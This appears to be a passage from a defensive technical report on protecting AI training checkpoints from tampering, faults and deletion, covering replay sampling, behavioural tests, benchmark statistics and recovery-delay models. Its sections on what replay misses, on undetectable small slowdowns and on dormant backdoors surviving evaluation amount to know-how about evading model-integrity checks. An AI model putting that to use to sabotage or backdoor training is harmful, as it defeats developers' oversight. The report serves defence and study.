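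Rerunning 1% of the segments takes about 1% of the original computation. For a run on 10,000 GPUs over 90 days, that is 216,000 GPU-hours, or 100 GPUs working for the full 90 days. But 100 GPUs may not be enough to reproduce the result exactly, because dividing the work differently can change the last digits. The developer may have to use a full-sized cluster for a total of 21.6 hours. If the developer runs 100 replays and each takes ten minutes to set up, that adds nearly 17 hours. Using fewer, longer segments would reduce the setup time but test fewer points in the run.

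Google already repeats more computation than this. *Gemini 2.5* reports that about 4.5% of the steps computed in training were replays or rollbacks to investigate problems. Google's software repeats steps whose metrics look suspicious, but repeating a random sample of steps can also find errors that leave the metrics looking normal.

### How much a sample catches

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, worked out the chance that a random sample exposes a falsified training record. If a share *s* of the segments is wrong and the verifier reruns *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one wrong segment is at least

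1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

For a run of 10,000 segments of which the verifier reruns 100, or 1%, this gives:

| Wrong segments | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.4% |

Sampling is therefore good at finding a fault or intruder that interferes regularly, but poor at finding a single brief error. The recorded hash catches a one-off change to a stored file without any sampling. Detecting a one-off change in live memory depends on whether a sampled check happens to cover it, unless the change affects only some of the parallel copies and comparing them reveals it.

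The formula also assumes that nobody can predict which segments the verifier will choose. In SciCheck, the choice depends on a random value generated after the trainer has recorded the hashes. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the verifier follows the procedure honestly, so a developer worried about insiders would need a verifier from outside the training team.

SciCheck was tested on 2,700 training runs, some with tampered gradients, wrong data labels or invented records. The system first compared gradient statistics with those of a reference run, then reran a few segments. The statistics revealed tampered gradients only when the tampering was strong, and missed invented records that copied genuine statistics. Rerunning segments caught those records about as often as the formula predicts, and each spot check took under 1.5 seconds. But the models had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters,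 so the results support the reasoning but provide little evidence of how much computation a large model would require. Unlike an exact hash comparison, SciCheck also accepts small numerical differences between results.

### Cheaper forms of recomputation

A developer can also recompute small pieces continuously. Ma and colleagues first tried comparing sums before and after each matrix multiplication, but this did not reliably detect the errors their faulty machines made. They concluded that recomputation may be the best option. One design they suggest adds a spare copy of the model, which repeats the work of a different regular copy at each step and compares the gradients. Wang lists 128 parallel copies for the largest Llama 3 model, so one spare would add 0.8% to the hardware and could check each regular copy once every 128 steps.

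Wang's system, SCOUT, has several machines repeat one layer's work with identical inputs and looks for a machine whose result differs from the majority's. For a 50-layer model, Wang estimates that testing one layer with three inputs every 20 steps would take 3/(20 × 50), or 0.3%, of training time. This figure is calculated for a sampled layer rather than measured over a whole run.

SCOUT also uses the results to decide which checkpoints are safe to resume from. For a mixture-of-experts model, it runs a list of tests covering the different shapes of data the experts receive, and certifies a checkpoint only after completing the whole list twice without an error. The second pass matters because a GPU could pass its test early in the first pass and corrupt the weights later in that pass, before the software saves the checkpoint.

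This test checks for hardware faults but does not rule out tampering. If someone had altered the weights on every machine in the same way beforehand, the machines would still agree and the checkpoint would pass.

### What replay misses

Replay also misses changes to the training code or data. In OVIG, the verifier reruns the declared training steps while holding everything except the hardware fixed. If an intruder has added a bug to the code or wrong examples to the data, the second run will include them too, so the hashes will match even though the model is wrong in both cases.

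The developer can narrow this gap by replaying from separately approved copies of the code and data instead of the training cluster's copies. A mismatch would then reveal any change to the cluster's copies that affected the result, but not a harmful change that reviewers had already approved. For data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every modification and filter, and requiring several people to authorise changes. This helps investigators trace an error, but somebody still has to recognise that an approved change was harmful.

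If the replay uses a different type of chip or a different version of the mathematical software, the last digits may change even when both runs are correct, so the comparison has to allow for small differences. Replaying on an identical system lets the developer compare hashes, but both runs may then have the same faults. A developer could replay most samples on identical systems and a few on a very different one to avoid shared faults.

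Rerunning everything since the trusted checkpoint would remove the uncertainty of sampling. But it would take as much compute as retraining, and would produce the clean checkpoint the developer wanted. Replay is therefore most useful as a routine check that keeps the trusted checkpoint recent, so that less training is at risk when something goes wrong.

### Standards and current practice

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a common standard for signing finished models of any format or size. It supports several kinds of keys. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every NVIDIA model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also adopted the format, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025).

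These signatures mainly protect a model on its way from the publisher to the user. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity, and basic signing is the first. At the second, signatures link a model to the earlier models and other components it came from, which is closer to what a developer needs for a series of checkpoints. At the third, signed records also describe how the developer trained and tested the model, and software can automatically reject a model that breaks the organisation's rules. CoSAI stresses that a signature does not guarantee that a model performs well.

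Sharif's draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, covers signed records of training data as well as weights. It is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how countries could check one another's training runs. It suggests that chips occasionally record a signed hash of the weights in their memory, and that a data centre trusted by both sides rerun parts of the training. Hashes from the chips would also help a developer detect changes made to weights after they are computed but before they are saved. The report rates this as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

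Much less is public about how the leading developers protect the checkpoints of unfinished models. Google, ByteDance and Poolside have described comparing or repeating computations to catch faulty hardware and software bugs, but those descriptions don't cover intruders. They also omit who can sign or replace a checkpoint, how often anyone re-hashes the backups and whether any copies are write-once. Developers have good reason to keep such details private, so these omissions are weak evidence that the protections are missing. Banerjee and Aarne found no framework for AI integrity comparable to RAND's published guidance on preventing the theft of weights, and they recommend that NIST develop voluntary frameworks.

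## Testing a checkpoint by its behaviour

A developer can also check a model by running it and examining its output, which engineers call behavioural regression testing. This can expose problems that a file hash misses, such as errors that were in the weights before hashing, or faults in the machines that run the model.

Behavioural tests are much better at showing whether a saved model has changed than whether a newly trained checkpoint is as good as it should be. To detect a change, the developer can record the model's output when saving it and compare later output against that exact reference. A newly trained checkpoint has no such reference, because nobody has the checkpoint that undisturbed training would have produced.

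### Comparing token probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A small change to the weights usually shifts these probabilities without changing the text. Suppose the original model gives "the" a 62.1% probability of being the next token, and an altered copy gives it 61.3%. Both write "the", so a reader notices nothing, but comparing the copy's probability with the one stored from the original reveals the change.

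Rounding limits how small a difference the developer can detect, because the last digits again depend on the order of additions. Machines that serve customers process several prompts together, and the order can vary with the number of prompts. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a 235-billion-parameter model received the same prompt 1,000 times, always chose the most likely token, and still produced 80 different outputs.

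Averaging reduces this noise. If the logarithm of a token's probability typically varies by 0.05 from one reading to the next, the average of 24 readings varies by about 0.01. Karvonen and colleagues note that a developer who keeps the same hardware and software can remove the noise by fixing the order of additions, as in deterministic replay.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) turned the averaging method into a test that outsiders can run on a model through its API. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat the request and compare the average probabilities with earlier averages. To check whether a difference could be noise, they pool the old and new readings, randomly split them into two groups many times, and count how often those groups differ at least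 as much as the real ones.

The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models were altered by fine-tuning them, adding random noise or setting some weights to zero. The accuracy figure below is the chance that a method rates an altered model as more different from the original than it rates an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
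|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of longer responses | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference between the first two accuracy figures is small enough to be chance, but the probability method was clearly better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected when a thousandth of the weights had been set to zero, whereas the algebra questions did so only when about a sixteenth had been. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

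### Detecting changed models from outside

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the interfaces they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many model providers, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the response. The original model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, even on settings meant to remove randomness. A tiny change to the weights can make the model return only one of them.

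With five such prompts and three responses to each, this method achieved an accuracy of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The best competing method that uses only text scored 0.61 at that price. However, the prompts have to suit the particular model, and the tester may need to find new ones after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every model.

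Both Chauvin studies also monitored commercial services. The token-probability study checked 189 of them hourly over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of the four providers contacted, two did not reply and two would not discuss details. The text-only study found lasting changes at 8 of 53 services in 23 days. One provider's public log confirmed that the provider had replaced a 7-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one. Most of the other detections remain unexplained, so it is hard to say how many were false alarms.

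A customer or developer with a trusted copy of the model can check individual responses. Karvonen and colleagues fixed the random seed that the provider used to choose tokens, then ran the trusted copy on the same text. When the provider ran the unaltered model, more than 98% of tokens matched. For the rest, their test measured how strongly the trusted copy preferred a different token. It detected a model stored at 4 bits per weight within 300 tokens, but subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000. When they accepted results from several types of GPU as normal, the smallest changes to one model became hard to distinguish from differences between GPUs. A developer who needs to detect small changes should therefore keep a separate reference for each type of machine.

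Comparing hashes is a simpler and more certain way to check whether a stored file has changed. Behavioural tests are more useful once the model is running, because its output also depends on the weights in memory, the software and any instructions added to the prompt. According to the token-probability study, altered instructions reached users of xAI's Grok model on the social network X in three incidents in 2025, two of which were blamed on rogue employees. Hashing the model's weights would not have detected these changes.

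These methods detect a difference but not its cause. A new GPU or software update may trigger the same alarm as tampering, so the developer needs a record of legitimate changes to check alarms against. A short prompt may also miss damage to parts of the model it barely uses. The 2025 tests changed about a thousandth of the weights or more, and none of the five models was a mixture-of-experts model, so the tests are weak evidence that the prompt "x" would reveal one damaged weight in a very large model.

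Behavioural tests are not a complete defence against someone who controls the service. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that token probabilities were the strongest software check for a substituted model, but concluded that no software method was reliable against a determined adversary. A developer worried about insiders would have to keep the test prompts and stored results away from the people who run the service.

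### What a loss curve can show

Because the weights are supposed to change during training, developers monitor the loss instead of checking that the model's probabilities match old ones. They plot the training loss at each step and measure the loss at intervals on validation text, which they keep out of the training data. A sudden jump, or a loss that stops falling too early, suggests that something is wrong.

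A model that is still improving, but too slowly, is harder to notice. The developer can compare the curve with those of earlier runs or smaller models, but healthy runs also differ from one another. In Tyagi and colleagues' fault experiments, the perplexity of healthy runs varied by about 1%, or about 0.01 in loss. A shortfall of that size could pass for normal variation.

Such a shortfall may still represent meaningful training time. In the 10,000-step experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, a gap of about 0.1 in loss corresponded to 3,000 to 4,000 steps. At the same ratio, a gap of 0.01 would correspond to 300 to 400 steps, or 3% to 4% of the run. This is only a rough conversion between small models, but it suggests that a meaningful amount of training can be lost even when the loss curve looks normal.

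### How many benchmark questions are enough

Benchmarks test whether a model can do particular tasks, but a score from a limited number of questions is partly luck. A developer who wants to detect a drop in the score has to choose an acceptable rate of false alarms and chance of missing a real drop of a given size. A common choice is a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size (80% power).

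If the developer compares only the total scores of two models, the number of questions each model must answer is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true accuracies and *d* is the difference between them. The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance and power. To distinguish 80% from 79%, the sum in brackets is 0.3259 and *d*² is 0.0001, so each model must answer about 25,600 questions.

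A developer can manage with far fewer by giving both models the same questions and checking which answers changed. Most questions are easy for both models or too hard for both, so the luck of getting easy or hard questions largely cancels. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, apply a standard formula for this case:

*n* = 7.85 × *r* / *d*²

Here *r* is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If *r* is 3% and accuracy falls by one point, 2% of answers have gone from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. The formula gives about 2,400 questions, on which the developer would expect 47 new errors and 24 new correct answers.

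| Drop to detect | What the developer compares | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | Total scores | 1,100 per model |
| 80% to 79% | Total scores | 25,600 per model |
| 80% to 79% | The same questions, 10% of answers change | 7,850 |
| 80% to 79% | The same questions, 3% of answers change | 2,400 |

Many published comparisons use too few questions to detect small drops. In a pilot study, Zhuang and colleagues tested four models on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, before and after reducing the weights to 4 bits. If 10% of the answers changed, the study could reliably detect only drops of about four points or more, and the largest difference it found was 3.2 points. Changing the wording of the prompt moved some scores by 2 to 10 points, so a developer can reliably compare scores only if the tests use identical wording.

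Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested the same-question method on a much larger scale in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. Their test uses only the questions on which the two models disagree. If the second model is no worse, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either model, so a large excess of new errors over new correct answers is evidence of damage.

They first reran an undamaged 8-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 questions, sometimes with different software or GPUs. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but the test did not flag the model because the numbers of changes in each direction were roughly equal. The test did flag it when they stored some of its intermediate results at 8 bits, which lowered accuracy by 0.79 points.

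The smallest drop they detected was 0.3 points, in a 70-billion-parameter model. A drop that large would occur by chance about one time in 40 if the model were no worse. With the number of questions they used, the test can reliably detect only drops of about 0.4 points or more, according to the formula from Zhuang and colleagues, so it would often miss a drop of 0.3.

A developer who tests every checkpoint also has to allow for false alarms. At a 5% significance level, hourly tests would produce more than one a day. Lowering the level to 0.1% would reduce this to about one every six weeks, but detecting the one-point drop in the last row of the table would then take about 5,100 questions instead of 2,400.

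Comparing a new checkpoint with the previous one can miss damage, because the new one should be better and the damage may only make the improvement smaller than usual. If accuracy should have risen by 1.5 points but rises by only 0.5, a test for a drop will not detect the damage, however many questions the developer uses.

### Whether altered weights stand out

Banerjee and Aarne expect the loss recorded for each checkpoint to reveal altered weights, and benchmarks to reveal model sabotage more generally. A damaged checkpoint's measured loss would match neither its recorded loss nor the loss curve through neighbouring checkpoints.

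The argument about recorded loss is persuasive for a finished checkpoint, because there is an exact reference to compare the file with. Suppose the developer measures the loss on 10 million tokens, and the loss on individual tokens varies by about 3. Choosing a different 10 million tokens would typically change the average by only 0.001. Using the same tokens each time removes that variation and leaves little except rounding. The token-probability experiments also support Banerjee and Aarne, because token probabilities revealed noise and zeroed weights at levels where a small benchmark was unreliable.

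However, somebody has to load the checkpoint and repeat the measurement, which is easy to neglect for an archived checkpoint. Like a hash, the recorded measurement also doesn't help if the damage happened before it was taken. The developer can then compare the checkpoint only with the expected curve, which is much less precise.

It is less clear that benchmarks would expose sabotage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two accounts of losses in model quality that its evaluations missed. None of the faults involved damaged weights, so checking the weights against their recorded loss would not have exposed them. The accounts are still evidence about how well a large developer notices when its model performs worse, whatever the cause.

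### Anthropic's postmortems

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults in the systems that served Claude to customers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes changes to its coding product.

| Fault or change | Dates | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August 2025, fix deployed on 4 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
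| Wrong settings for generating tokens | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Some requests to three models |
| Compiler fault in choosing tokens | Late August to 4 September 2025, or 12 September for one model | One model confirmed, two others possible |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code users who kept the default |
| Loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
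| Instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Later tests showed a 3% drop |

Users began to complain in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how it distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong type of server. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Other customers saw no problem, so the reports seemed to contradict one another.

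Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The early fault would have been hard to detect from an average score. If affected requests were 10 points less accurate, a fault in 0.8% of all requests would lower the overall score by 0.08 points, and detecting that drop would take almost 4 million questions per test. A fault in 16% of requests would lower the score by 1.6 points, which would take about 10,000 questions per test to detect.

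Adding questions to the test would not have helped if none of them reached the faulty servers. In response, Anthropic planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software. After some English prompts produced Thai or Chinese text, it added a test for unexpected characters.

The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Anthropic's tests had shown that lower reasoning effort made the model slightly less capable, but the company misjudged what users wanted and accepted this in return for faster responses. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the loss of earlier reasoning, which lasted 15 days.

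The instruction to write briefly had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the problem only when it removed lines from its instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction immediately. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes the missed drop to an evaluation set that was too narrow.

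A 3% drop should not be hard to measure. If it means a fall from 80% to 77% accuracy, a developer could detect it by comparing total scores on about 2,900 questions. About 900 would be enough if the developer used the same questions both times and 10% of answers changed. The difficulty was choosing tests that covered the affected work.

In one respect, altered weights would be easier to notice than these faults, because every request to that copy of the model would use them. The faults in 2025 affected only some requests, and the loss of reasoning in 2026 depended on how long a session had been idle. But Anthropic had millions of users, whose complaints prompted both investigations, while the developer of an unreleased model has no such help. Nobody was deliberately hiding the cause, either. The two episodes therefore give some reason to doubt that benchmarks will quickly expose sabotage,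 but they are weak evidence of how noticeable a change to a stored checkpoint would be.

### Narrow damage and broader tests

An average can hide severe damage to a small part of a model's abilities. Suppose a test covers 57 subjects equally, and damage lowers accuracy in one of them from 80% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The overall score falls by less than one point. About 10 questions per model from the damaged subject would usually be enough to detect the drop. Testing 57 subjects separately creates more false alarms, and allowing for them raises this number to about 20.

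Kübler and colleagues found a possible real example when they stored one model's weights at 8 bits. The model's overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant. The drop on the worst-affected benchmark was significant, with a result that would occur by chance about one time in 74. They ran several such tests on many models, so this could be a false alarm, but a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had no reason to investigate.

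The same problem affects the loss. If damage raises the loss from 2 to 6 on text in a rare language that makes up 0.1% of the validation set, the average rises by only 0.004. That rise is clear if the developer has an exact record of the same checkpoint's loss, but it could easily pass for ordinary variation on the loss curve of a run in progress.

Reporting results by subject, language and type of task makes narrow damage easier to see, if the test set covers the affected area. Adding more questions of the same kind only makes the existing scores more precise. To detect other damage, the developer needs different tasks, such as long conversations, tool use, and programming work that requires the model to remember earlier decisions. In Anthropic's case, for example, the loss of reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle, so short questions could not have exposed it.

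Developers sometimes shorten test sets to save time, which can make narrow damage harder to detect. Kübler and colleagues ran one benchmark ten times with some randomness and found that almost half of its 12,032 questions had the same result every time. The remaining questions included 86% to 89% of the answers that changed in two later comparisons. The shorter test is therefore more efficient for detecting general weakening, but it omits questions that the model always answers correctly, and a sudden failure on those would be a clear sign of narrow damage. A developer could run the short set often and the full set less often.

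Patterns in a model's behaviour can reveal problems that its scores do not. Counting how often each answer appears exposed some of the single flipped bits described earlier. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions during the 2026 episode and found that the model was doing less research before editing files and that the depth of its reasoning had measurably declined. Developers can collect such statistics during normal use without writing new test questions, though a change in what users ask for can produce the same patterns.

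When a test finds a drop in performance, the weights may not be the cause. Kübler and colleagues tested a 4-bit model that scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. The drop was much less severe when they spot-checked the same checkpoint with different software, which suggested a bug in the first program. A developer can avoid discarding good weights by loading a suspect checkpoint in a second program and an older checkpoint in the first.

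Broad tests are much less useful against subversion than against sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a backdoor can stay dormant during evaluation. So if a developer knows that someone has altered a checkpoint, good scores are evidence that it still works, but not that it is safe to use.

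## Comparing the delay from deletion and from corruption

The delay from each attack depends mainly on how old the surviving copies are, how long the damage goes unnoticed, and how long the developer takes to find the cause. Nobody has published these figures for an attack on a large training run, but a simple model with assumed values can show which factors matter most.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer is 90 days into a training run when an intruder gains write access to every checkpoint on the training cluster. The developer also makes a weekly copy and keeps it offline, where the intruder cannot reach it. All of these values are assumptions:

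| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Average age of the newest offline copy | 3.5 days |
| Time to restore a copy and resume training | 1 day |
| Total delay if the developer catches tampering at the next load | 1 day |
| Undetected time if the developer misses it | 7 days |
| Diagnosis after late discovery | 3.5 days |
| Chance of catching it at the next load | 80% |
| Time to rebuild a wholly lost model | 90 days |

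Deletion delays the run by the time needed to redo the work since the last surviving copy plus the time to restore that copy, or 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 days. This assumes that the run also stops. If it kept going, the machines would still have the current state in memory and could save a new checkpoint.

Suppose the intruder corrupts only the latest checkpoint. If the developer notices when the software next loads it, confirming the damage and resuming from a slightly older checkpoint takes a day. If they miss it, training continues from the damaged weights for a week. By then the developer has overwritten the clean checkpoints on the cluster and must restore the last offline copy made before the tampering. They lose 3.5 days of work from before the tampering and 7 days from after it, then spend 3.5 days on diagnosis and 1 day restoring the copy, for a total delay of 15 days.

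*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) uses the same sum for accidental errors in scientific computing. In its model, the time lost to each error is half the interval between checkpoints, plus the detection time, the downtime and the recovery time. Counting diagnosis as downtime gives the same 15 days.

With an 80% chance of early detection, the expected delay from corruption is

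0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.8 days

which is slightly less than the 4.5 days from deletion. The two are equal when the chance of early detection is 75%. Below that, corruption does more harm on average. The 80% is a guess, and the true figure could be close to 100% for a stored file whose hash is out of the intruder's reach, or far lower for damage that occurred before anyone computed a hash.

One day to restore may be optimistic. Wan and colleagues report that restarting after an ordinary failure often takes more than ten minutes on about 10,000 GPUs. After an attack, the developer may also have to rebuild the systems around the model. In a survey reported by IT-Online, 16% of organisations recovered from ransomware in less than a day and 55% within a week. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026) reports that 55% of British organisations recovered within a week, while 16% needed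 one to six months. These figures cover whole businesses, so a training cluster might recover faster.

### Changing the assumptions

Each row below changes one feature of the worked case. The last column gives the chance of early detection at which corruption and deletion cause equal delay. If the chance is lower, corruption causes more delay.

| Case | Deletion (days) | Corruption (days) | Equal at |
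|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 4.5 | 3.8 | 75% |
| Restoring an offline copy takes a week | 10.5 | 5.0 | 53% |
| The intruder alters every checkpoint on the cluster | 4.5 | 6.6 | 100% |
| No offline copies | 90 | 20.9 | 11% |
| Only the newest offline copy kept | 4.5 | 20.9 | 96% |
| Half of missed changes heal | 4.5 | 2.3 | 46% |
| Finished model with clean copies | 1 | 3.1 | 100% |

As the third row shows, the delay depends heavily on whether a recent clean checkpoint survives. If the intruder alters all the recent checkpoints, a developer who notices at the next load still has to use the offline copy, so even early detection leaves a delay of 4.5 days. The delay from corruption is then always at least as long as the delay from deletion. However, altering many files gives the developer more chances to find a mismatch while the run is still going, when they could save a new checkpoint.

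Without offline copies, deletion causes a much longer delay than corruption that the developer catches early: the full 90 days, compared with one day. If the developer misses the corruption, the delay can reach 100.5 days, because the developer also loses the following week of training and the time spent on diagnosis. The developer would have to miss corruption about 89% of the time for its average delay to match that of deletion. Even then, the developer would have a damaged model, which may be good enough to keep training.

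Keeping only the newest offline copy has the opposite effect. After a deletion, that copy is all the developer needs. But if tampering goes unnoticed for a week, the weekly backup replaces the last clean copy with a damaged one, and the developer has to start again. Corruption is then more harmful than deletion unless the developer catches at least 96% of it early.

Researchers have long known about this problem with accidental errors. *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) notes that an error can pass through any number of checkpoints before it is detected, so recovery may take several attempts. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) recommends keeping more than one checkpoint even when detection is fast, because an error may be detected while the software is saving the newest one.

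Aupy and colleagues also estimate the risk that no clean copy remains. If undetected times follow an exponential distribution with average *u*, and the developer keeps *k* copies made *T* days apart, the chance that the damage is older than all of them is at most

e^(−(*k* − 1) × *T* / *u*)

If copies are made weekly and corruption goes undetected for 7 days on average, this limit is 37% with two copies and 2% with five. Keeping all 13 weekly copies of a 90-day run would take 182 TB, about a seventh of the size of the daily archive described earlier.

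If half of the missed changes heal and nobody notices them, the expected delay falls to 2.3 days. It does not fall if the developer discovers the tampering and goes back to the trusted checkpoint anyway.

A finished model has no training progress to lose, so deletion causes a delay of only the one day needed to restore it. If corruption is missed, the developer has to diagnose the problem and restore the model, and may also have to repeat work that relied on the damaged model. The table's figure of 3.1 days is based on the developer having to repeat a full week of that work. If none of it needs repeating, the figure is 1.7 days. Deletion is therefore a weak attack in this case, and corruption does more damage to the schedule, though still a limited amount.

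### The limit on hidden harm

So far the model treats a missed change as wasting all the training that follows it. A change that slows training slightly does much less harm:

hidden delay = slowdown × undetected time

A 2% slowdown that lasts 50 days delays the run by one day. A 10% slowdown causes the same delay in 10 days, but the developer is more likely to notice it. To match the 4.5-day delay from deletion, a 2% slowdown would have to last 225 days, far longer than the 90-day run. A slowdown that lasted the whole run would have to average 5%.

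Whether a developer would notice a 5% slowdown depends on how much healthy runs vary. The earlier rough conversion from small models implied that a loss of 3% to 4% of a run, or 2.7 to 3.6 days out of 90, could pass for normal variation. Wan and colleagues report that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time training productively, so ordinary interruptions took up at least 3%. A slowdown within normal variation would therefore lose about as much time as the interruptions developers already tolerate.

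Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a much larger hidden slowdown that happened by accident. The company was training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 384 GPUs. Each layer was split between two GPUs, and a bug gave both halves the same random seed, so their starting weights were not independent. The loss fell smoothly and the logs looked normal.

After about two days, roughly 1 trillion tokens into a planned 11 trillion, the team compared the model's benchmark scores with those of an older model at the same stage. The new model scored worse, despite having nearly twice as many parameters and better data. The team confirmed the cause by training a small model with and without the split, and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap. They then restarted from scratch, because the model would probably have ended up no better than its predecessor despite costing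 almost twice as much to train.

If the team had missed the bug, it would have wasted about half the cost of a month-long run, but they lost about three days. This supports the view that large hidden harm does not stay hidden for long. However, the team had saved checkpoints from a similar model to compare with, and had already tested nearly every other component, so there were few places left to look. A developer training a new kind of model may have no such checkpoints, and even this team would probably not have noticed a 2% shortfall.

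The loss curve would be a poor substitute for that comparison. Zheng and colleagues deliberately changed 10% of the numbers in a training run by 1% or 10%. At first, the loss differed from an undisturbed run's by less than 0.1, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

The delay could exceed this limit in two ways. First, damage to an ability that the developer doesn't test could remain hidden until release, when fixing it might require extensive retraining. Second, the developer may overreact. After 50 days at a 2% slowdown, going back to the start of the damage would discard 50 days of work to recover one day of lost progress. Hugging Face advises basing the decision to restart on the cause and severity of the problem, and many problems can be corrected during a run. In this example, the sensible choice is to remove the cause and continue, unless the developer fears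 that the intruder also planted a backdoor.

### Corrupted backups followed by deletion

An intruder cannot reach an offline copy to delete it. But the copy will be damaged if the checkpoint was already damaged when the developer copied it, or if something damages it during copying.

Suppose the last four weekly copies are damaged and nobody has tried to restore them. While the live run is healthy, the delay is zero. If someone then deletes the checkpoints on the cluster and stops the run, the developer has to go back to the fifth copy:

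3.5 + 4 × 7 + 1 = 32.5 days

Deletion alone would have caused a delay of 4.5 days and the damaged backups alone would have caused none, so the other 28 days come from the combination. If all the copies were damaged, the delay would be the full 90 days. A developer who restored a damaged copy without noticing the damage would also lose the training done from it.

The second step is already common in ransomware attacks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an annual summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that ransomware groups increasingly target backup systems and delete backups from cloud storage, which it calls "recovery denial". These groups destroy backups openly to force a payment, and the summary does not describe any of them quietly corrupting backups first.

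### What the averages leave out

Deletion causes a more predictable delay than corruption. In the worked case, it delays the developer by 1 to 8 days, depending on when they last made an offline copy, and there is a 71% chance that the delay is at least three days. Corruption has only a 20% chance of causing a delay that long, but it can cause one of 15 days. An attacker who needs a short delay at a particular time would therefore prefer deletion, even if corruption caused a longer delay on average.

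The attacker also cannot easily tell whether corruption worked, as with older forms of sabotage, because a developer who catches the change at the next load may say nothing. Deletion causes a visible interruption, but the attacker may still not know how good the backups are.

Distrust of recent checkpoints could add more to the delay than anything in the worked case. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days between an intruder's entry and discovery. If the developer distrusts every checkpoint from those 14 days, it has to go back to the newest copy from before the intrusion, which is on average another 3.5 days older. The delay is then 18.5 days, including the restore. It is the same whether the intruder deleted the checkpoints or altered one and the developer caught the change at the next load.

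Intruders had undetected access for a median of 122 days in espionage cases, and also in cases where North Korean IT workers had obtained jobs under false pretences. One espionage campaign went undetected for nearly 400 days. These figures don't measure how long altered data went unnoticed, but an intruder with 122 days of access could have arrived before a 90-day training run began. Every checkpoint from the run would then have been saved after the intrusion began, and the developer would have to use hashes, replay or tests to decide which to trust.

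The first visible symptom may not help the developer choose a checkpoint either. Zheng and colleagues found that faulty GPUs produced wrong numbers well before the loss changed, so the last checkpoint before a spike in the loss may already be damaged.

### Defences that reduce both losses

The same model can compare defences. Here "faster restores" means that practice has halved both the restore time and the delay after early detection:

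| Defence | Deletion (days) | Corruption (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Daily offline copies | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Faster restores | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Hash checks that catch 99% of changes at loading | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| All three | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Daily offline copies cut the delay from deletion by two thirds but barely reduce the delay from corruption, most of which is time spent before anyone notices the corruption and then diagnosing it. A developer who improves only the backups would therefore make corruption the more damaging attack. The developer also needs hash checks, which cut the delay from corruption but barely affect the delay from deletion.

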